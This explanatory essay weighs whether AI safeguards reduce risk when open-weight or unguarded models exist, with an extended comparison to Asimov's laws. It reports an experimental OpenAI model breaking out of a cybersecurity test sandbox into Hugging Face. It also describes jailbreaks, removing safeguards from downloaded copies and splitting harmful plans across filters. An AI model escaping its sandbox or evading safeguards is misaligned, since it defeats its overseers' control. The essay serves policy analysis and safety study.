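# Can safeguards constrain advanced AI when anyone can build systems without them?

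## What safeguards are, and the argument that they cannot work

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm or helping a person to cause it. Developers (the organisations and people who train, modify or release AI models) put some safeguards into the model itself and others around it. Developers and governments also set conditions on a model's release. Critics often object that these measures bind only the developers who adopt them, so someone else will build or release a system without them and the danger will remain. Defenders usually reply that a measure can reduce a danger without removing it. How far either side is right depends a good deal on the safeguard and the harm in question.

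### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights against one example after another. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anyone who has the finished weights can avoid that cost, run the model for the price of the computing, and alter it with some further training, called fine-tuning.

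Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which answers their requests without giving them the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Either a company controls the user's dealings with the helper, or the user takes the helper home. Some services fall between the two, letting customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private.

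Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, and others run on a personal device. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users can remove many safeguards from their own copies.

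### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests until it usually declines them. This makes refusal likely but not guaranteed, and people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around it. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

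For that reason, developers of closed models rarely rely on refusals alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one developer's full set of defences. The developer trains the assistant to follow a written "constitution" that forbids help with large-scale harm. A separate program, the input filter, checks every request and immediately rejects and logs the harmful ones. An output filter looks for jailbreaks that got through. A user who keeps making suspicious requests is temporarily suspended, then warned, then banned, and the developer can report the case to the police. When a new jailbreak is discovered, the developer adds it to the training data for the assistant and the filters.

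At least one developer has already needed account monitoring of this sort. After news in September 2026 that people had used the American developer Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, the company said it had banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News.

Restricted access means that only some customers get a given model or ability. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it (cited in Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, 2026). Release rules set the conditions a model must meet before anyone outside the company can use it, such as passing tests for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues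 report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks state which abilities in a model would trigger which extra protections.

| Safeguard | Who puts it in place | Who can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, during training | Any other developer; anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy |
| Input and output filters | Whoever runs the model, or builds a product on it | Anyone who runs a private copy; a product builder who skips optional filters |
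| Account monitoring | The company that provides the service | A provider that chooses not to look; anyone who runs a private copy |
| Restricted access | The developer | A developer who sells to all comers or publishes the weights |
| Release rules | The developer by choice, or a government by law | Developers who make no such promise and whom no law reaches |

Some safeguards depend on the product builder in the table. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues the controls that large providers offer and finds that providers leave many of them for others to enforce. Anthropic runs safety filters on its own servers. OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) includes a framework for filters, but the business using the toolkit writes and applies the rules. OpenAI also recommends verifying customers' identities but does not require it. A safeguard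 can therefore be missing even when the model is closed and its developer is careful.

### Rules for the machine, for its maker, and defences outside

Refusals and filters are rules for the machine, while other rules apply to the people who make it. Developers adopt voluntary standards by choice, and no authority can compel them to comply. Most of the risk management that Bengio and colleagues survey is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. Professional norms are similar but weaker. A doctor who breaks the norms of medicine can lose the licence to practise, but most countries require no licence to write software, so a programmer who ignores the norms of the trade may lose colleagues' respect, or a job, and can still train a model. Unlike standards and norms, law applies to developers who never agreed to it, as far as the state can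 find and reach them.

Other defences do not depend on the developer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Hospitals and utilities can rehearse their response to a cyberattack. A bank that phones a customer before releasing a large payment will stop some frauds, whether a closed model, a downloaded model or a person wrote the scam email. This is called resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and repair harm whatever tool caused it. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one more layer behind the technical safeguards, but caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI in particular.

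This sorting matters because the sceptic's complaint is quite accurate about refusal training and voluntary standards but does not apply to the bank.

### The argument in four premises

Sceptics usually state their case in a sentence or two. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, cites a slogan from the same side, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The full argument has four premises.

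1. Safeguards bind only those who adopt them.
2. Some developers will not adopt them.
3. The systems those developers produce will be capable enough to do the harm.
4. Nothing else will stop or offset that harm.

From these the sceptic concludes that safeguards do not meaningfully lower the total risk.

The premise that safeguards bind only those who adopt them is nearly true by definition when the safeguard is a training method or a promise. A law does not need the developer's consent, so whether the premise holds for laws depends on enforcement.

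Holdouts plainly exist, and the sceptic needs only one. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers already differ widely in the safeguards they apply. A holdout also doesn't have to be malicious. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* warns about anyone who could run powerful AI without safety measures, "either on purpose or by mistake".

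Whether the unguarded systems will be capable enough is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the harm. Writing a convincing scam letter takes less capability than finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, Hedlin reports. Some harms require a fixed level of capability, which trailing models will eventually reach. Others are contests between attackers and defenders, where the lag means an attacker using an open-weight model can face a defender using a closed model that is months ahead.

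The premise that nothing else will stop the harm depends more than the others on which danger is being considered. On hacking, Astral Codex Ten predicts some billions of dollars in damage, then public panic and a ban on open weights, long before anything like a collapse of the internet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that biology will be different. He wrote in July 2026 that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The premise could therefore hold for the use of a downloadable model to cause a pandemic but not for the use of the same model to commit payment fraud.

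If all four premises hold, some harm gets through despite safeguards. But the conclusion requires that as much harm gets through as would without them, which the premises do not show. For that to be true, either nearly everyone whom a safeguard blocks must move to an unguarded system (a shift that crime researchers call displacement) and succeed there just as well, or one unguarded system must do so much damage that the good behaviour of all the others hardly matters. Sceptics do not always say which of these they mean, though it makes a large difference.

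### Misuse and loss of control

The displacement argument applies to misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. The danger comes from many separate attempts by people with very different skills, and the safeguard stands between the person and the model. Its effect depends on how many people give up, how many turn to an alternative, and how well that alternative serves them.

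Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can stop in time. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight presents the sceptical argument about it as a daydream. A careful person solves the extremely hard problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone. A sloppy neighbour admires the result, builds another without solving the problem, and everyone dies. The story involves no displacement, because the neighbour wanted a useful machine and was not trying to get around an obstacle to doing harm. The argument depends on the assumption that a single unsafe system could be enough to kill everyone.

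The two dangers also call for different safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, distinguishes measures that prevent misuse from those that prevent malfunctions or limit the resulting damage. Banning suspicious accounts helps prevent misuse but does nothing about a system that malfunctions in its developer's own laboratory. The relevant safeguards in that case are training the system to have the goals its makers intended (alignment), monitoring its behavior closely, and running it in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what it can access.

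Sandboxes also fail. Hall recounts that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Because OpenAI does adopt safeguards, the incident fits poorly with the sceptic's division of developers into careful and reckless, but it doesn't help those who defend safeguards either.

### The reply

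Few defenders of safeguards claim that they will prevent all harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) asks developers to show that the risk of misuse from a given release is "tolerably low". Defenders reply that reducing harm is worthwhile even when eliminating it is impossible, and that people accept this about airport screening and many other imperfect precautions.

The case for safeguards is stronger when the alternative is having none. If the best closed models refuse to help someone with an attack today, that person can turn to a model some months behind. Without safeguards, they would have the frontier model, and so would everyone less determined, many of whom would not look for a substitute if refused. Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. They also judge that taking harmful models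 down from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones.

Safeguards such as logging and bans can also help a company learn what people are attempting. They also provide time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and argues that if the closed models were aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Safeguards can also improve. Computer Weekly reports that officials at the AI Security Institute found some way around every system they tested but still described huge strides in protection.

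A sceptic can answer that safeguards also have drawbacks, which should be weighed against their benefits. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter backed by more than 270 companies and organisations, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

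### Two questions under one dispute

Much of this disagreement persists because the two sides are answering different questions. dynomight asks whether anyone can make sure that nobody builds an unsafe AI, "anywhere, forever". The reply is about whether the world is safer with safeguards than without them. A person can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second, just as most people think locks reduce burglary without preventing all of it. Cappos told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", but he was talking about what a determined user can do to a downloaded copy. He could be right even if filters on closed models prevent a good deal of harm.

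Answering the second question requires comparing two worlds, only one of which anybody can observe. For open releases, Bengio and colleagues describe making this comparison using marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. A safeguard can be assessed in the same way, by how much it reduces that danger. They also warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one, a point that both sceptics and defenders of safeguards could use.

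For some harms, the two questions are largely separate. When there are many attacks and each does limited damage, a filter that stops a third of them is clearly useful even if nothing prevents the rest. But if a single failure could be final, the remaining unsafe systems matter far more, and a safeguard's value depends on how much it reduces the chance of that failure.

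## Asimov's laws and the question of who builds the robots

The best-known safeguards for thinking machines come from fiction. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942 and applied them to nearly all the robots in his later stories. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast episode on human-robot interaction, says that journalists and policymakers often tell him Asimov has already solved the problem of machine ethics. In order of priority, the laws are:

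1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots work out a further law, the Zeroth Law, and rank it above the others. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm, and it can require a robot to injure one person to protect everyone else.

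Popular discussion of Asimov's laws tends to confuse two failures. A robot that has the laws can still do harm, or somebody can build a robot without them. Most of Asimov's plots are about the first failure, while the sceptic's argument about AI is about the second.

### Robots that have the laws and still do harm

In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch a fuel that the human crew badly needs, but the fuel is in a place dangerous to robots. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article for computer professionals, treats Asimov's stories as design experiments and explains what goes wrong. The order is weak and the robot's drive to protect itself is strong, so the robot circles the fuel at the distance where the two balance. It breaks out of the loop only when a man walks into the same danger and the First Law outweighs everything else.

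In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley reasons that a murderer could divide the deed among several robots. One robot puts poison on an arrow without knowing that it is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy without knowing that it is poisoned. Neither robot knowingly breaks the First Law. Baley accuses the roboticists of fraud for leaving out the words "to its knowledge", since a robot can avoid only the harm it knows about. Adding those words would make the law more accurate but wouldn't make anyone safer, because the robots would still lack the information. Similarly, a filter on an AI model that checks one request at a time may allow every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole, particularly if the planner spreads the steps across several companies' models.

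The word "harm" is hard to apply even when a robot knows all the facts. Clarke describes a mind-reading robot that counts hurt feelings as injury and therefore tells people whatever they want to hear. Bartneck asks his guest Sean Welsh, a philosopher of robotics, whether a robot should step in when its owner orders fast food. Welsh answers that one greasy burger does little damage but one every night for ten or twenty years might damage the heart, and that people would resent a robot that nagged them about it. Becher's *The Three Laws of Robotics Explained* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus as saying that nobody knows how to get a machine to recognise "harm" or "justice" in a general way.

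For a long time engineers could not get as far as these problems. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, P. W. Singer (2009) reports that when people asked Rodney Brooks, of the robot maker iRobot, whether his machines followed the laws, he told them, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." (This Singer is a strategist who writes about war, not the philosopher Peter Singer.) Another roboticist, Daniel Wilson, objected that the laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" Brooks's difficulty was technical, so even a company that wanted to install the laws could not have done so.

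### Why Asimov's robots nearly all have the laws

A company called U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men makes the robots in Asimov's early stories. It has a large competitor in "Escape!" (1945), but Asimov gives it a stronger advantage than a dominant market share, because his robots think with a "positronic" brain and the laws are part of that brain's design.

Asimov was not consistent about whether a robot could be built without the laws. In the earliest stories, the laws are a carefully engineered feature that the company's staff could change. Later he made them part of the mathematics underlying the robot's brain, so a brain designed without them would not work. Building a robot without the laws would then require redeveloping the theory from scratch, which a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks would take a century.

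As Clarke points out, the company also leases its robots and never sells them, which lets it withdraw old models after no more than 25 years. Because it still owns a robot working in somebody else's house, it is also fairly clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

So the laws hold in the fiction largely because leaving them out would be so expensive. An AI developer, by contrast, saves time and money by skipping refusal training and still has a capable model.

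Clarke saw that the laws could not ensure that robots were built to follow them. If every robot is to obey the laws at all times, he writes, it must be illegal for a manufacturer to make one that doesn't. Since robots would presumably end up building other robots, he adds a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to help design or make another that is free of the laws. In Gregory Benford's *Foundation's Fear*, a sequel to Asimov's fiction set much further in the future, a conspiracy of law-abiding robots has secretly kept humanity from rediscovering the positronic brain for thousands of years. When scientists start building tiktoks, simple machines without the laws, the conspirators plan to get rid of the machines. Even in Asimov's universe, then, the conspirators did not think safeguards inside robots were enough once other people could build machines without them, so they also tried to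 control what was built.

### The customer who wanted a weaker law

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is the story most relevant to AI policy, and it involves no outlaw. Researchers at a military station on an asteroid sometimes work in gamma radiation, which is harmless to people for short periods but quickly destroys a positronic brain. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, ruining themselves and interrupting the work. The station therefore obtains some robots with only half of the First Law, which may not injure a human being but don't have to prevent harm.

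A researcher loses his temper with one of the modified robots and tells it to get lost. It takes him literally and hides among 62 others that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains why this is urgent. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not break the shortened law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the law would not require the robot to catch it.

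Calvin finds it by pretending to be in danger and making the robots believe that gamma rays between them and her would make a rescue attempt useless. The rays are actually harmless infrared. Only the modified robot has learned at the station to tell the two apart, so only that robot moves to save her. It then attacks her to keep its secret, and her colleagues destroy it.

The firm with all the expertise weakened its own safeguard here, at the request of a government customer that had a sensible reason. The change was small and invisible from outside, and the people involved kept it quiet because they expected a public outcry. Control over production let the company put the laws in every robot but did not oblige it to do so.

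A world with many developers is worse off in at least two ways. If U.S. Robots had refused, the station would have had nowhere else to go, but if one AI company turns a customer away, the customer can ask another. Calvin also knew that exactly one robot in the room had been altered, and how, while an outside investigator may not know that an altered copy of an AI model exists.

### Buyers who want machines that can do harm

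Singer thinks the most important reason nobody applies Asimov's Three Laws is that they conflict with what people want robots for. Much of the money for robotics research, he wrote in 2009, comes from the military. The military is a lawful customer with a reason to leave out each law. It wants robots that can kill, such as Reaper drones armed with Hellfire missiles. It does not want them to obey just any human, because an enemy such as Osama bin Laden could then command them. It also does not want a strong survival instinct in machines it buys for dangerous missions.

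This is a good argument against expecting every builder to install the same rules, but a weaker one against safeguards in general. An army that wants its robot to obey only authorised soldiers wants a stricter safeguard than the Second Law provides. Clarke notes that the laws give even a robot's owner no special standing, so any passer-by could cancel the owner's order. Without the rule against harming people, the military robot is still dangerous to its targets, but limiting who may command it reduces the danger from thieves and hackers.

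Singer would rather discuss the ethics of the people who make and use robots. He asks what code a young roboticist could consult about what to build, and who should be allowed to use the results. Rules programmed into a robot can't settle these questions, because they concern the choices of its makers and buyers.

### What the laws would ask of institutions

Clarke discussed this in more detail than Singer, and some of his list resembles current AI policy. A robot would need a controller that detected when its behaviour might violate the laws, then reported the problem or shut the robot down. Auditors would have to look for tampering and hidden back doors in the programming, and other controls would have to check the auditors. The law would have to specify in advance who pays for harm. Professional bodies would need to revise their codes of ethics, and once their standards had matured, legislatures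 in hundreds of jurisdictions would probably have to work out how to enforce them. Clarke also doubted that politics could produce laws precise enough for an engineer to program, and expected "fuzzy generalities" instead.

He concludes that nobody can reliably constrain robots with a set of rules. The evidence is thin, since he takes it from stories whose author needed the laws to fail for the sake of the plot. The list of institutions is better supported, because it follows from the requirement that every robot have the laws, whatever the laws are.

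Clarke also predicted that most of a machine's values would be implicit and scattered across the system, and therefore hard to replace. This fairly describes a language model, whose tendencies are spread over billions of weights.

### Constitutions

Wilson's objection that the laws are in English no longer holds. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can now steer a robot with rules in ordinary language, because language models can read them. Developers use these written constitutions in two ways. They can have a language model criticise and revise its own answers using the written principles, then adjust its weights by training it on the results, which replace some of the human ratings it would otherwise need. Alternatively, they can put the text at the start of the model's instructions each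 time it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

Google DeepMind's first robot constitution, from 2024, was inspired by Asimov. According to Becher, it required robots to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google DeepMind also gave the robots automatic limits on force and a physical kill switch.

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, replaced the few handwritten laws with rules drawn from examples. Their software took photographs of ordinary homes and offices and added a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. A model then proposed good and bad instructions for the scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. Another program repeatedly searched for a case that would break a rule and amended the rule to cover it. When the team applied this procedure to Asimov's First Law, the flat ban on injury became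 a duty to "minimize harm", which would let a robot perform life-saving surgery.

The team tested the constitutions by asking models whether an instruction was undesirable and comparing their answers with people's. Amending one constitution raised agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the models scored with no constitution or a human-written one, but the models still disagreed with people on about one question in six. The test measured judgement about described situations, and a robot that judges correctly may still act badly.

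How these constitutions are installed matters more here than how they score. They are text at the start of a prompt, so whoever controls the prompt can edit or delete them. The team considered this an advantage, because a factory may want its robots to freeze when people come near, while a hospital needs them to work close to patients. But the officials in "Little Lost Robot" could have made their change to such a robot just by editing the text. The team warned that a constitution is ineffective outside a secure system. It proposed a separate, guarded "safety brain" that would check each instruction before the robot's body carried it out, but had not built one.

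Later work has concentrated on making the models themselves more reliable. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from the same company, describes the common-sense constraints on a robot among people as "innumerable", far more than Asimov's three laws. Its approach combines reasoning about such constraints with low-level systems that prevent collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a harder set of tests and found gaps that developers would have to close before AI could meet industrial safety standards. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, all the major models on those tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the camera images together. Their makers have since replaced those 2025 models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics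 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls the company's newest reasoning model for robots its safest yet at following safety constraints, and announces a test of whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure.

The company in Asimov's stories made both the brain and the robot. The two can already come from different companies. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents software for testing general-purpose language models as robot controllers. Its safety test gives four unsafe instructions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers set up each of their test suites with a first model in under two days. A person who wants a robot can therefore choose among brains from several firms, each with its own training and its own standards for refusing instructions.

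### How far the comparison goes

Asimov's stories support the sceptic on one point, which is that a built-in rule covers every machine only if somebody controls who makes the machines. A closed model is the nearest thing today to the leased robots in the stories, while an open-weight model is more like a robot sold with the tools to alter its brain. Leasing lets a company control its own products but not its competitors'.

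The comparison misleads people who expect a trained model to be bound as Asimov's robots are. His robots cannot knowingly break a law, because the design of their brains prevents it. Jailbreaks show that a trained model has only a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. Even a careful manufacturer with no competitors could not promise customers, as U.S. Robots did, that its products would never knowingly break the rules.

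Training does have an advantage over coded laws, because a language model can judge that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove without anyone first defining "harm" for it. Marcus's objection has therefore lost some of its force. But almost all of the progress has been on the problem that occupied Asimov, how a machine should interpret its rules, and a developer who does not want the rules can leave them out as easily as before.

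## Who can build or obtain a capable system

Someone who already has a capable model can easily leave out the safeguards, so whether "anyone" can build an unguarded system depends on how they get the model. They can train a frontier model from scratch, train a weaker one from scratch, train a model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or download weights that a developer has published. These options differ so much in cost that almost anyone can afford to download a model, while most people clearly cannot afford to train a frontier one.

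### Training from scratch

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires very large data centres. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in these centres. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, but it labels both figures speculative. It gives no figure for most newer closed models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training at this scale also takes talented researchers, because it is a difficult engineering problem.

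Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models produced in 2025, with 59 from the US, 35 from China, and one each from France and the UK. Many of those were presumably well short of the frontier. In May 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, led Epoch AI's index of model capability, with Meta a little behind.

More organisations can train something weaker. Epoch AI lists over a dozen, in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates, that have trained a language model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The capability of these models varies widely. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates trained Falcon-40B with about a ninetieth of the computation used for GPT-4, and it scores 22 points below GPT-4 on the index. That is a wide gap, since Epoch AI's measurements show the frontier rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Moonshot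 AI, a Chinese company, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's computation for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scores 22 points above GPT-4.

Kimi K2.5 also comes within two points of GPT-5, which is less than six months older and, if the speculative estimate is right, took more than ten times the computation. A company that could not have afforded to be first therefore came close soon afterwards.

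### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues explain the falling price with two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars yields *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on how much hardware a dollar buys. Those operations yield performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on how good the training methods are. Together they give *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Engineers keep improving both the hardware and the methods, so a fixed budget buys better performance each year, and reaching a given level of performance takes less money.

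Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Practical abilities, including dangerous ones, depend on performance but may appear suddenly as it improves. Nobody can reliably predict how much it will cost to build or obtain a system with a particular dangerous ability.

The clearest figures come from image recognition. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months, so a training run that cost $1,000 in 2017 should have cost about $6 in 2021. The actual cost of training one standard image classifier fell from over $1,000 to $5 in those years. The evidence for language models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost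 at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and that cost falls tenfold every two years. A company with $100 million can train such a model now, a company with $10 million can do so in two years, and a group with $1 million can do so in four. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

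Meanwhile, the rich company keeps spending $100 million. In two years that buys a model that would cost $1 billion today, and in four years one that would cost $10 billion. This is the performance effect. Because everyone's spending power grows by the same factor, the rich company stays ahead and will probably be the first to encounter the next dangerous ability too.

In practice, the leading developers have tended to pull further ahead than this, because they have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. But once a model can do a task about as well as it can be done, further spending adds little and other developers catch up. This matters most for harms that require only a fixed level of ability.

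The arithmetic also assumes that everyone trains a model of their own. Distillation avoids part of that cost, and downloading avoids all of it.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer needs an account with the stronger model's provider, money for its fees, a second model, and enough computing power to train it. The second model can be a downloaded one, so a small team could copy a narrow skill this way. Coming close to frontier models on all kinds of tasks is much harder, and probably only a company that already trains large models could do it.

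American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese companies over such accusations. Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". His company has an obvious interest in the matter, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, have accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei says he has never aimed to shield Anthropic from competition.

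The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's newest model is worse at hacking than its general scores would suggest. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, leaving a copier few good answers to learn from. But the same pattern could appear if Moonshot had focused on ordinary programming, so the test results do not settle the accusation of distillation.

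Nor is distillation wrong in itself. Hedlin proposes that the leading closed developers sell American open-weight developers the right to do it.

If the accusations are true, they weaken the sceptic's claim that holdouts would carry on regardless of what careful developers do. A developer who learns from a closed model's answers depends on that model, and would probably fall further behind if the model's owner detected the bulk copying and closed the accounts. Keeping the weights secret also does not keep all of a model's abilities secret, because every customer sees its answers.

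### Downloading a model and running it

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, the model beat the best models Anthropic and OpenAI were then selling, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The download is about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder because the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The chipmaker AMD (2026) tested K3 on a machine with eight of its data-centre processors. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, recommends eight Nvidia processors and says that many teams could not afford to own such a machine. Hobbyists have priced the cheapest workable private set-up, a cluster of 16 small AI computers, at around $100,000.

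Few individuals would spend that much on hardware, but they can rent it and still run a private copy. Vast.ai's guide recommends renting, though the company's business is renting out such machines. A customer who doesn't need a private copy can pay a company that already runs the model.

Prices for this kind of access are low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices. The institute ran the open models through other companies, so its own costs may have differed.

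Anyone who wants to avoid a host's filters and account monitoring needs a private copy of the model. For the largest models, that requires either a lot of money or a rental contract.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Fewer people than that download it, because one person or program can fetch the same files many times, but they still far outnumber the organisations that could have trained the model.

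| Route | Cost | Hardware and skill | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Very large data centres and an expert research team | A handful of companies, mostly American |
| Train a weaker model | About half a million dollars for GPT-3's level in 2022, far more for a strong model | A cluster of AI chips and an experienced team | Dozens of organisations, perhaps more |
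| Distil a stronger model | Fees for the answers, plus further training | A model to train and accounts with a better one | Many for a narrow skill, few for a near-frontier model |
| Download weights | Nothing for the files, a few dollars for many hosted tasks | A personal computer for small models, about eight data-centre processors for Kimi K3 | Almost anyone can obtain them, but far fewer can run the largest privately |

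### How far behind the downloadable models are

How useful the download is depends on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

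The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

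The true gap may be wider still. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. Epoch also cannot count models that closed developers have not released. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares private and public tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also mentions that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and that poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

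The evidence on hacking is more direct. UK AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks graded from beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on both tests. The lag was six to ten months in its internal tests of models from most of 2025.

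The network result is the weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and a model may stall because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill. The simulated network also had no defenders. The institute adds that it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

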